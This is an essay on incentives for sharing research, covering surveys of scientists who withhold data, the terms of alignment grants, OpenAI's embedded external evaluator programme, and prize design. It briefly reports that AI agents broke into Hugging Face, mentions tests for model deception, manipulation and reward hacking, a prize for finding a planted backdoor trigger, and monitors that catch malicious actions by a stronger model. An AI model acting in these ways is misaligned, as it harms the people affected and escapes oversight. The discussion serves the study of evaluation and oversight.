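Scientists decide what to share according to the penalty they expect for being scooped, and they expect a much larger one than Hill and Stein found. For *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had completed a very promising project and that a rival had published the same result in *Science*. If the rival's paper received 100 citations, respondents expected their own to receive 41. That is a loss of 59 percent, nearly three times the measured loss of 21 percent.

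| | Scientists' estimate | All races in the data bank | Races most like the survey example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, after submission | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) quotes Hill as saying that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not." The gap between scientists' estimates and the data is large enough to hold up despite some doubts about the survey. Only 822 of 8,984 scientists replied, and the most worried may have been the most likely to answer. Respondents may also have counted rival papers that overlapped with theirs in ways the data bank does not record. More important for openness, the 3 percent figure comes from a secretive field. Four in five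 respondents rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication, so it is hard to know how often rivals would have beaten them if they had shared earlier.

If scientists decide whether to withhold based on how much they expect to lose by coming second, overestimating that loss makes secrecy look more profitable than it is. In the two-stage project, a team gained 8.3 out of 100 by withholding its dataset when the whole reward was for the detector and the runner-up got nothing. If the runner-up instead always finishes and gets 21 percent less than the winner, the gain from withholding falls to 1.7. A team that expects the runner-up to get 59 percent less would expect a gain of 4.9. The hope of finding a collaborator, or a dislike of secrecy, could outweigh a gain of 1.7 more easily than one of 4.9.

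If scientists exaggerate the penalty equally at both stages, though, the threshold for sharing doesn't change. The fear causes secrecy when it is mainly about the final result. If a team facing a 30/70 split expects a 21 percent penalty on the dataset and a 59 percent penalty on the detector, it has 6.3 at stake in the first and 41.3 in the second. The second figure is more than four times the first, so the team withholds. Hill and Stein asked only about a project good enough for *Science*. Scientists may worry less about smaller results, which would be worse for openness.

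A team that overestimates how often rivals win has more reason to publish its dataset immediately, so better information could make withholding the data look safer. Hill and Stein hope that their findings will ease fears and encourage openness. They may well be right about scientists who avoid talks and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) because they think losing a race would ruin them. But scientists who publish early out of fear might wait longer.

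### How often scientists withhold

Eric Campbell and colleagues published the best-known survey of withholding in 2002. It sampled 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health (Harvard Gazette, *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics*, 2002). Among geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or information about published work, 47 percent had been refused at least once in the previous three years.

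Academics refused only about 10 percent of requests for data or materials, according to *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003). Even at that rate, someone who made six requests would have a 47 percent chance of at least one refusal. Only 12 percent of respondents admitted refusing anyone. Some had probably forgotten or preferred not to say, but a few people with popular materials could also account for many refusals. Still, 28 percent of geneticists said that a refusal had left them unable to confirm published research.

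Many of the reasons had little to do with priority. Respondents could give several reasons, and among geneticists who had deliberately withheld something about published work, 80 percent said producing it took too much effort. Another reason, given by 64 percent, was to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 percent wanted to protect their own. A funder can address the first reason cheaply by paying someone to clean up and document the data.

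Those requests all concerned published work, while an interim result is usually still unpublished. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) describes a survey of 1,820 university geneticists, about 30 percent of whom had withheld unpublished results from other academics at least once in three years. Priority mattered more here. Of those who had withheld results, 75 percent rated protecting their students' ability to publish as very important, 67 percent said the same about protecting their own, and 21 percent said so about agreements with industry sponsors.

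Of the same geneticists, 91 percent agreed that scientists should share results freely with all their peers. But 51 percent also agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority, so at least 42 percent agreed with both. Heesen cites two surveys in which more than 90 percent of scientists recognised a norm of sharing, and adds that most follow it consistently. Even if most scientists share their finished papers, that is little evidence that they share interim results.

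Timing probably explains much of the contradiction. Campbell and Bendavid asked 79 university technology transfer officers, who manage patents and licences, separately about sharing before and after publication. Nearly 99 percent thought academics should share freely with one another after publication, and about 30 percent thought they should do so before. These officers have commercial duties that most scientists lack, but a scientist could also favour free sharing after publication and not before, without feeling hypocritical.

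In the American Scientist survey, more than 52 percent of geneticists who had shared before publication said it had led to collaborations and new publications, and 35 percent said that someone had scooped them. The second figure calls for some caution, because scientists judged for themselves whether a rival had used their work, and the rival might have published first anyway.

### Who withholds

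Competition is the most consistent predictor of withholding, as the theory would suggest. Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers*, modelled two kinds of sharing and tested the models on a survey of German and British bioscientists. Specific sharing means answering a colleague's request, such as one for the labelled conversations. The scientist weighs the lost advantage against the chance of a favour in return. General sharing means presenting unpublished results openly, as at a conference. The scientist can get feedback but risks someone in the audience using the idea without giving credit.

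More competition reduced both kinds of sharing. Scientists without tenure were less likely to grant individual requests but no less likely to present their results openly. An earlier version of the study, *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists*, found that large teams granted requests more readily than small ones but were less likely to share openly. A funder who counts conference talks could therefore miss a junior researcher's refusal to share data, and could mistake a large team's willingness to share with its contacts for openness to the field.

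Withholding data is also linked to commercial interests and training. *Codifying Collegiality*, a paper on data-sharing policy, reports that 44 percent of geneticists and 32 percent of other life scientists said they had withheld data when Campbell and colleagues surveyed them in 2000. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that those who withheld were more likely to be men, to have ties to industry beyond research funding, such as consulting work or shares, and to have been discouraged from sharing during their training.

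Jerry Thursby and colleagues surveyed a larger group, 7,103 active faculty researchers in nine fields. The survey covered disclosure before publication and examined norms, competition and commercial orientation together (Price 2018, *New Research Article*). Including several fields matters because customs differ, and a scientist may not know which one applies. *To Share or Not to Share?*, a study of life scientists, argues that people can value the norm of sharing and still break it when they are unsure what it requires.

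Hill and Stein recount that crystallographers, who solve most protein structures, were once a small community with an honour system that discouraged anyone from taking up a project another group had under way. The system broke down as the field grew and became more competitive. The Protein Data Bank tried to attract deposits with direct appeals and prize drawings, but deposits became nearly complete only after journals required them for publication. Even then, scientists didn't have to share their data until the paper came out.

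### How far this applies to alignment

None of these surveys covers alignment researchers as a group. The closest group is the computer science trainees in *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers that focused on the life sciences and included computer science and chemical engineering for comparison. About 23 percent of the trainees surveyed had asked for information, data, materials or programming and been refused. According to LabOnline's *Secret science business*, the computer science and engineering trainees were more likely than the life scientists to say that they had refused someone else. This is a reason not to assume that people who write software share more freely, but the survey was done before most machine learning researchers posted their papers online ahead of review.

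Alignment researchers now have easy ways to publish small results. The lie-detector team could post its dataset with a short preprint and describe its failed approach on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss unfinished work. Both posts would carry a public date. Vale and Hyman (2016), in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, argue for establishing priority this way, by disclosing work first and judging its quality afterwards. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey by bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, in which about 2 percent of respondents said they had lost priority or the chance to publish in their preferred journal because of a preprint, though the researchers with the most to fear may never have posted one.

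A public date helps researchers only if someone rewards it. If employers and grantmakers count a forum post when they choose between applicants, the post raises the reward for an early stage of research above zero in the sharing condition. If they look only at finished papers, the post gives rivals the result and brings its authors little reward.

The prize may also be harder to divide when it is a job. Two papers can split citations 56 to 44, but if a company has one opening and two candidates have built similar detectors, a lead of a few weeks could decide who gets it, and the priority premium would be close to the whole reward. However, employers seldom judge candidates on a single race, and they can interview both. A runner-up usually cannot prove to readers that it would have finished without the winner's paper, which Hill and Stein, following Dasgupta and David, give as one reason credit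 goes mainly to the winner. A grantmaker with progress reports from both teams can check this, and can fund both.

The citation penalty for being second could well be smaller in alignment than in structural biology. A protein has one structure, but a second lie detector might use different conversations or work on models where the first one fails. Journals also caused most of the penalty for proteins, and they have less influence where readers find new work through preprints. However, alignment's faster pace makes losing a race worse. A biologist who loses can spend another 1.4 years extending the project, and the protein will still be the same. After that long, few people may still use the language models on which an alignment team tested its detector.

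Grantmakers could measure how much alignment researchers withhold. They already receive reports on what their grantees tried and found, and could compare these with what the grantees had made public a year later. This would not rely on anyone's memory, and it would include failed approaches, which outsiders can almost never find. Grantees who knew about the comparison might report less, so a funder would probably have to keep it separate from renewal decisions.

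## Grants and the terms attached to them

A grant pays the lie-detector team's salaries whether the team publishes its dataset, describes it in a confidential report or leaves it on a server. In the two-stage project, the money therefore gives the team no reason to choose sharing over withholding. The incentive to share has to come from the team's reputation, its hopes for the next grant or the written terms of the current one.

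Suppose both teams care only about their next grant. If the funder will give it to whichever team first publishes a working detector, both do better by withholding the dataset. If the funder instead gives more than a fifth of the credit for publishing the dataset first, both do better by publishing it. This change costs the funder nothing extra, but applicants have to know in advance how the funder will judge them.

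Researchers who publish early to help win their next grant also have to believe that there will be one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs the Alignment Project, planned to open a second round in the summer after its first awards, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who were publishing early to impress UK AISI therefore have less reason to do so.

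### Credit for private reports

Grantmakers usually hear about a result before the public does, and this can remove the incentive to publish it. Under the 30/70 split, a team does 4.2 worse by withholding its dataset if only publication earns credit. Suppose the funder instead gives the 30 to whoever first reports a finished dataset in confidence. A team that finishes first can then collect the 30 with a progress report, tell nobody else, and raise its chance at the detector from one half to two thirds. Since it finishes first in half of cases, it now does 5.8 better on average by withholding.

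The funder has to make part of the reward for the dataset depend on publication. Changing the split doesn't help, because the team can collect any reward for the dataset without publishing it and still keep its head start. Only the part that depends on publication counts towards the sharing condition, so with two equal teams it must be at least a quarter of the reward for the detector. At a 30/70 split, that means at least 17.5 of the dataset's 30. The funder can give the remaining 12.5 for a private report, so the team still gets some reward for telling it about work that isn't ready to publish.

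### The timing of reviews

A team will often have a finished detector by a late review, but seldom by an early one. If the dataset takes an average of six months and the detector twelve, as assumed earlier, a team working alone has a 40 percent chance of finishing both within one year and a 46 percent chance of finishing only the dataset. Within two years, the chances are 75 and 23 percent.

A team that has only the dataset when its grant comes up for renewal can either publish it or ask for more money with nothing public to show. Teams face this choice about twice as often with yearly reviews as with reviews every two years. Reviews can also come too early. After three months, the team has a finished dataset only 39 percent of the time, so a funder who requires publication by then will mostly get unfinished datasets, which would probably still contain the hedged answers that the labellers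 had marked as deceptive.

Frequent reviews encourage sharing only if the funder looks at what the team has made public. The Alignment Project's standard agreement provides for monthly reviews and monthly reports to the funder. This reporting could make a team more open with the UK government without making it more open with other researchers.

### Ideas exposed to reviewers

Researchers also disclose their plans to funders when they apply for grants. The Alignment Project's first call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at least 740 teams described their plans and received no funding. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had up to 500 words to explain what problem they would solve, how, and why their approach was new. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks refining their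 proposals with a research sponsor before a separate panel judged them.

In a small field, the people qualified to review a proposal are often the applicant's rivals. The guidance allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were original members of the coalition, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. A university team could therefore be describing its next experiment to a company that can run it sooner. This is not evidence that any reviewer has taken an applicant's idea, and one who did would risk serious damage to their reputation for a single experiment. But an applicant who suspects it could happen has a reason to withhold information.

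This exposure encourages teams to publish finished results but withhold plans. A team with a completed dataset benefits from posting it before applying, because a public date protects its credit if a reviewer later does something similar. The application form also accepts preprints among the five earlier outputs it asks for. Because the limit is five, a researcher who already has five substantial papers gains nothing on the form from posting a small result. A plan for the detector earns no credit until someone carries it out, so the team is better off describing it vaguely, or proposing a safer project and keeping the best idea for later.

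A funder can reduce applicants' exposure by asking for less information at the start. In its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, first asked for a 300-word expression of interest and requested research plans and budgets only from applicants it wanted to investigate further. According to its *Request for Proposals*, that information and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision on a small grant. But a reviewer who knows less about a plan is more likely to choose applicants by reputation.

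### The terms of current alignment grants

The UK government has published the *Grant Funding Agreement*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's standard contract for the Alignment Project. Under the agreement, researchers own the intellectual property rights in the material they produce (the rights "will vest in the Grant Recipient"), and the department receives a "non-exclusive irrevocable and royalty-free" licence to use that material to support other projects.

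The licence allows the department to publish the material and license it to others, and the definition of material covers databases, reports and know-how produced during the grant. That would include the lie-detector team's labelled conversations and any report on the failed approach. If the team withheld the dataset, the department could apparently release it or pass it to another group, but only if it knew the dataset existed. Publishing a team's data against its wishes would also probably lead later grantees to include less detail in their reports.

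The agreement forbids grantees to disclose confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the department. This doesn't seem to stop grantees from publishing their own findings, because they own what they produce, even though the agreement's definition of confidential information includes anything the two sides develop in the course of the funded work. It is less clear whether the ban covers ideas that come up in conversation with UK AISI's staff. Researchers on the institute's alignment team can advise grantees throughout a project, and the agreement lets either side use "techniques, ideas or know-how" gained during the grant in its normal business, as long as it discloses nothing confidential. This helps knowledge to spread, but it also gives a grantee worried about publishing first a reason to be careful in its monthly reports.

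Those reports are less private than reports to a foundation. The department may use them to publicise a project, and may have to release them under freedom of information law. It can also suspend a grant, reduce it or demand repayment if it judges progress unsatisfactory, although it must give the grantee a chance to fix any problem that can be fixed. A team that finds after three months that its approach isn't working might therefore hesitate to report it.

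The department could use the same contract to secure early release. The payment schedule has an empty column for each month's deliverables, and an annex lists performance measures for each project. Writing "public release of the labelled conversations" in the third or sixth row would make that release an obligation. The application guidance is looser. Applicants are asked how their findings will be "disseminated, shared with key stakeholders, and/or applied in practice", and a team that planned to brief only AI companies could answer that honestly.

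DSIT's agreement covers only the projects that the department itself funds, and other coalition members may use different terms. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the £27 million total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and that Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant. The announcement contains no terms on publication or intellectual property, so an outsider can't tell from it whether a team paid with OpenAI's money owns its results, or whether anyone else may release them.

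Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The call contains no terms on publication, code, intellectual property or confidentiality, so any such terms would be in the individual grant agreements. The call's choice of topics may still have encouraged sharing. One of its 21 research areas was interpretability benchmarks, which are useful mainly if other groups can run them.

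Some university projects in that call could receive their money as a gift, which made it easier to keep overheads under the 10 percent limit. Universities usually accept gifts without promising specific outputs, so a funder who makes a gift to save on overheads may be unable to require publication.

Companies can also give researchers access to their tools. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) offers researchers studying the safety of open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. Anyone can download open-weight models, so other groups can repeat the experiments without asking a company for access. A team therefore gains less by keeping its methods secret, and critics can find mistakes more easily. The company also invites negative results on one topic, safeguards that survive tampering.

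### Whether the sponsor's identity matters

Companies now fund some of the research meant to keep their own products safe, so it matters whether industry money makes academics more secretive. Most of the evidence comes from biology. In *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 3,394 life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 replied. Of these, 19.8 percent had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, for reasons that included applying for patents, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of undesired results. Among the same respondents, 8.9 percent had refused to share results with other university scientists.

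After adjusting for other differences, Blumenthal and colleagues found that scientists with industry research support had 1.34 times the odds of such a delay, and scientists commercialising their own research had 3.15 times the odds. If a scientist would otherwise have a 15 percent chance of delaying, those ratios raise it to about 19 percent and 36 percent, respectively. Commercialising one's own research was therefore a much better predictor of delay than industry support.

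DSIT's grant agreement for the Alignment Project requires the funded work to be "research-based and non-commercial", but the programme also offers grantees venture capital for commercial alignment products. A team could build a dataset under the grant and then form a company to sell a detector based on it. If alignment researchers behave like life scientists, that company would threaten the dataset's release more than OpenAI's share of the fund would.

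A survey of this kind can't show that industry money causes secrecy. Companies prefer to sponsor research that could become a product, and scientists might keep such research quiet whoever paid for it. Some scientists may also be naturally secretive and more willing to accept a sponsor's conditions. Either would produce a correlation between industry funding and secrecy even if the money changed nobody's behaviour.

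In *Delay and Secrecy*, Dirk Czarnitzki, Christoph Grimpe and Andrew Toole (2015) used survey data on individual academics in Germany to try to separate the effect of sponsorship from differences in who gets sponsored. After modelling which researchers obtain outside sponsorship, they still found that industry sponsorship was associated with more delay and more secrecy. This correction relies on a factor that affects who gets sponsored but has no influence of its own on secrecy, which is difficult to prove. A related survey of 837 German scientists, by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Maikel Pellens, found that those with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for research materials. Outside funding in general made no difference to refusals, so who provides the money does seem to matter.

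More persuasive evidence comes from researchers who did not choose to change sponsors. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Tania Babina and colleagues (2023) linked grants at 22 American universities to researchers' patents, publications and careers, then examined what happened after large, temporary cuts in federal funding for a researcher's narrow field. Private money replaced part of the lost funding. The affected researchers published less and founded fewer high-tech companies, but they patented more, and private firms owned more of the additional patents.

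A shift towards sponsors who want to own results explains both the fall in papers and the rise in patents. A smaller budget alone could explain the fall in papers but wouldn't obviously explain the rise in patents. Babina and colleagues found support for the shift in contracts between universities and companies. Their study suggests that replacing public money with private money makes research less open, even when the researchers are the same, though it doesn't measure delay or refusals to share.

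How much of this applies to alignment depends on how the money reaches researchers. In a typical industry contract, one company chooses the project and may have the right to read a paper before publication. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project goes through a government programme, and OpenAI says it doesn't influence the selection process. If so, it can't affect openness by choosing projects, and it may not be able to do so by reviewing papers either, depending on the agreements with grantees. OpenAI could still affect openness because researchers know it may be their next employer.

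UK AISI could learn more from its own records. Its staff invited full applications for 101 proposals, of which 41 received no grant. Comparing how soon the funded and unfunded teams release data, code and failed attempts would give some evidence of the grant's effect, since both groups passed the same first assessment. Comparing projects on DSIT's terms with those on other funders' terms would come closer to showing the sponsor's effect, but with only 60 projects, this comparison could detect only a large difference.

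### When the support is access

The lie-detector team needs to read large models' internal activity to find out why its classifier misses most of their lies. For the most capable models, only the developer can allow this. A grant can't buy that access, and the developer can make it conditional on publication terms.

OpenAI began its largest experiment with such access in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from the inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Apollo had been arguing for access on that scale. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that testing a model just before its release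 could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI. They will review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training runs. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for further access.

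Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will have access to at least one of these. If its researchers built a dataset of deceptive conversations from such a model, a reward for early publication wouldn't get it released, because they have already agreed not to publish. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but not to researchers elsewhere.

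Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months, and Apollo plans to publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

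Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluators' freedom to describe the limits of their own work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Without it, a report with no alarming findings would look the same whether the evaluators had found nothing or OpenAI had removed what they found. When evaluators can disclose that something is missing, each removal makes readers more suspicious of OpenAI, although they still can't tell whether it removed a trade secret or something embarrassing.

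By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers will therefore know to read a reassuring report from Apollo with caution, which they might not have done if Apollo had been barred from disclosing the limits.

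OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this is among the seven principles for assessors that the company published in September. Computer security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. This argument is weaker for a finding that nobody could exploit, such as that one of OpenAI's tests for deception doesn't measure deception. Other companies may be relying on similar tests and would benefit from hearing about the finding at once.

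Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. METR has more freedom to choose what it studies. OpenAI has agreed to give it access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR can set its own priorities within that run.

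A grantmaker can make the next grant depend on what a team has published, whereas OpenAI will decide how much access Transluce gets in the broader assessment they intend to run after the pilot, in early 2027. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot apart from computing, equipment and workspace, which removes one reason to please the company. But OpenAI could still narrow access in the next round if Transluce publishes something damaging. OpenAI would have to consider how that would look, and Transluce has promised to report which requests for access the company declined.

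### Critics of the programme, and three dismissals

Several safety researchers think the programme breaks Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said conversations with employees matter because "They tell you what you're missing." Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

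OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Some of the mistrust dates from October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its technical contact for the two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported both accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about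 safety concerns or speaking out."

The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. NPR reported that they also worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

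The public record doesn't settle which account is right, and the two overlap more than either side's summary suggests. A company can have a genuine rule about sensitive information, and an employee can break it while trying to give an evaluator what the evaluation needs. The uncertainty may affect the remaining staff more than the answer would. An engineer who isn't sure which conversations with METR or Apollo are safe can avoid the risk by not talking to them at all. The evaluators would then miss whatever that engineer knew and would have no refusal to report.

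## Prizes for reaching a target first

An inducement prize is winner-take-all if the whole purse goes to the first team to meet the target, as in the $5 million lie-detector prize described earlier. The organiser pays nothing for the labelled conversations, however useful they are. In the two-stage project, this is the 0/100 split. If its rival shares, a team expects 58.3 by withholding its dataset and 50 by sharing it. The advantage of withholding is the same if the rival also withholds, so withholding is the dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other team does.

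### Credit from outside the contest

Teams also care about rewards that the organiser doesn't control, such as citations, job offers and the next grant. Suppose these make publishing the dataset first worth $200,000 to a team, and publishing the detector first worth $400,000. Two equal teams will share the dataset as long as it is worth more than a quarter as much as the detector. Without a prize it is worth half as much, so they share it, and they still do if the purse is less than $400,000. A $5 million purse raises the value of the detector to $5.4 million. The teams would then share the dataset only if it brought them more than $1.35 million in outside credit, and very few datasets are worth that much.

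A large purse may also attract more teams, which partly offsets the incentive to withhold because each team then has a smaller share of the total ability. On the same figures, each additional equal team lets the purse grow by another $400,000 before withholding becomes profitable. A $5 million prize would need fourteen equal teams to prevent that. If one team is much faster than the others, though, adding slow teams does little to reduce its incentive to withhold.

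Publicity for the winner has the same effect as prize money. It raises the reward for building the detector, so work on the dataset has to earn more credit from outside the prize to be as rewarding.

### What the organiser can reveal

Organisers usually know things that contestants don't, including how each team scored and whether anyone has met the target. They can publish this information during the contest, at the end or never. The organisers of an alignment prize described in *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER*, for example, promised to name the winner but not to publish the judges' scores.

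News that a rival has succeeded gives a team a reason to continue, because it shows that the target can be reached, but it also means there is less prize money left to win. News that every rival has failed has the opposite effects. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) analyses what an organiser should reveal when nobody knows whether the innovation is possible. In its model, teams pay for their own effort and the organiser benefits only from the first success.

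In a public winner-take-all contest, the organiser announces any success immediately, and the first team to succeed gets the whole prize. In a hidden equal-sharing contest, the organiser says nothing until the deadline, then divides the prize equally among every team that has succeeded.

In a numerical version of their two-period example, two teams compete for a prize of 100 over two years, and each year of work costs a team 8. There is an even chance that a good enough lie detector is possible. If it is, each team has a two in three chance of building one in any year it tries. Suppose both teams fail in the first year.

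In the public contest, both teams know about both failures, and the chance that the detector is possible has fallen to 10 percent. Even a team with no remaining competition could expect only 6.7 from another year's work, so both quit. In the hidden contest, each team knows only about its own failure, which leaves the chance at 25 percent. A team that succeeds can expect about 56, since it will probably have to split the prize. Another year is therefore worth 9.3, more than it costs, so both teams continue. The chance that someone eventually builds the detector is 49 percent in the hidden contest, compared with 44 percent in the public one.

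The organiser has to both hide the results and divide the prize. If it hides the results but still gives the whole prize to the first team to succeed, a team in its second year can win only if its rival has failed, so the team should plan as if its rival has failed. If the organiser divides the prize but announces results, learning that both have failed discourages the teams as much as before.

Halac and colleagues find that the public winner-take-all contest is better when everyone knows the target is achievable, or when half the prize would not justify a team's costs. The hidden contest is better when even a prize split among every contestant would keep a team working. Between these cases, the organiser should stay silent until a certain number of teams have succeeded. These results cover contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one.

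The hidden contest has an advantage because it conceals failures, which are often what other alignment researchers would most like to hear about. In the model, news of a rival's failure can only discourage a team, because there is just one approach to try. But a real team that learned about the lie-detector group's dead end would save three months. The model also has no interim results, so an organiser can't use it to decide whether to release a dataset halfway through.

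An organiser can announce that a team has succeeded without revealing how. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for an algorithm that made its film recommendations 10 percent more accurate, and tested entries on data that contestants could not see. Halac and colleagues point out that a contestant could probably not have proved success to rivals without giving them the algorithm. Netflix, however, could publish the score. If the organiser of a lie-detector prize did the same, rivals would learn that someone had reached 90 percent but would still have to label their own conversations. A leaderboard may keep contestants working, but it does little to stop them from duplicating each other's work.

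Announcing a team's breakthrough can hurt that team even if its method stays secret. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) models a race in which a team needs two breakthroughs before a fixed deadline. The leader already has one but tends to put off work, and the chaser has none. If the organiser has promised to announce the chaser's first breakthrough, the leader can relax until the announcement comes, and then starts work sooner than it would have without one. If the organiser has promised silence, the leader has to guess whether the chaser has had a breakthrough, and starts at some point between those two times.

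The chaser gives up if its first breakthrough takes too long. It holds out at least as long in the hidden contest as in the public one, because a first breakthrough is worth more if it doesn't alert the leader. In theory, public announcements could make the leader start earlier or later, but in Chen and Liu's numerical examples they make it start earlier unless the deadline is short.

A company might have finished its own labelled dataset a year ago and moved the staff to another project, while a university group is still labelling. If the university publishes its dataset, the company learns that it has a competitor and may put its staff back to work on the detector. The university therefore has a reason to keep its dataset private, even though the company has no use for the data.

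### Whether prizes suit alignment

Delaney's *AI safety prizes*, posted in July 2026, sets out when funders should prefer prizes to grants, and expresses doubt that most alignment research meets those conditions. Its first argument for prizes is that funders often can't identify the likely winner, because applicants know things about their own prospects that they can't convincingly prove. If funders could identify the likely winner, they could give that team a grant instead.

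A winner-take-all prize can make it harder for grantmakers to tell which team is likely to succeed, because it discourages teams from publishing datasets and partial results, which are some of the best evidence grantmakers have. It also excludes teams that can't pay their own costs until they win. Delaney recognises this second problem and suggests combining prizes with some upfront funding.

Delaney's next condition is that judges can easily verify a solution, as they can with a mathematical proof. Delaney thinks alignment mostly fails this test because nobody can describe a solution in enough detail to write the rules, and entrants will exploit any gap between the rules and what the funder wants. For example, if the organiser's labellers made the mistake described earlier and also marked hedged answers as deceptive, a detector of hedging would win the $5 million.

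Some of Delaney's examples suggest that narrower targets are possible. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out a hidden trigger that they had planted in an open-weight model, so they already knew the answer. Delaney also imagines a prize for a supervisor, built on a weak model, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a set reliability and within a set computing budget. Checking whether someone has solved such a task is easier than predicting whether the solution will matter for more capable models. Delaney warns that a prize for a particular interpretability technique could look much less relevant within a year.

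The objection most relevant to openness is that prizes discourage collaboration, so teams waste effort on intermediate results that others already have. The two-stage project supports Delaney on this point. But a prize may also attract people who would otherwise have done no alignment research and had nothing to share. A single team needs 18 months on average to finish the detector. Adding a second team of equal ability cuts the average to 9 months if both teams share their results and 11 months if neither does. The second team therefore saves seven months without sharing, compared with nine months with sharing.

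The comparison is less favourable if the prize also makes existing teams secretive. Two teams that were sharing would have finished in 9 months. If the prize stops them from sharing but attracts a third team that is just as good, the average is 8.4 months, which is slightly faster. If the third team works at half their speed, the average is 9.9 months, so the prize has slowed the work. Neither figure includes the value of the dataset to people outside the race.

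It is hard to predict how many capable outsiders a prize would attract. In 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours investigating a very large alignment prize, and guessed that a reasonably successful one would attract 175,000 hours of research. A $100 million prize would then cost about $570 per hour of research. The researcher assumed the prize would get one-fortieth of the attention given to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize, but later doubted that comparison. A colleague pointed out that unless most entrants were new to alignment, the contest would mainly move existing researchers from one problem to another.

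The size of a prize may matter less than organisers expect. A reader who had been involved in an essay contest argued, in reply to Delaney's post, that people overrate large sums and underrate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. If that is right, an organiser could attract newcomers with a small prize, which would discourage sharing less than a large one.

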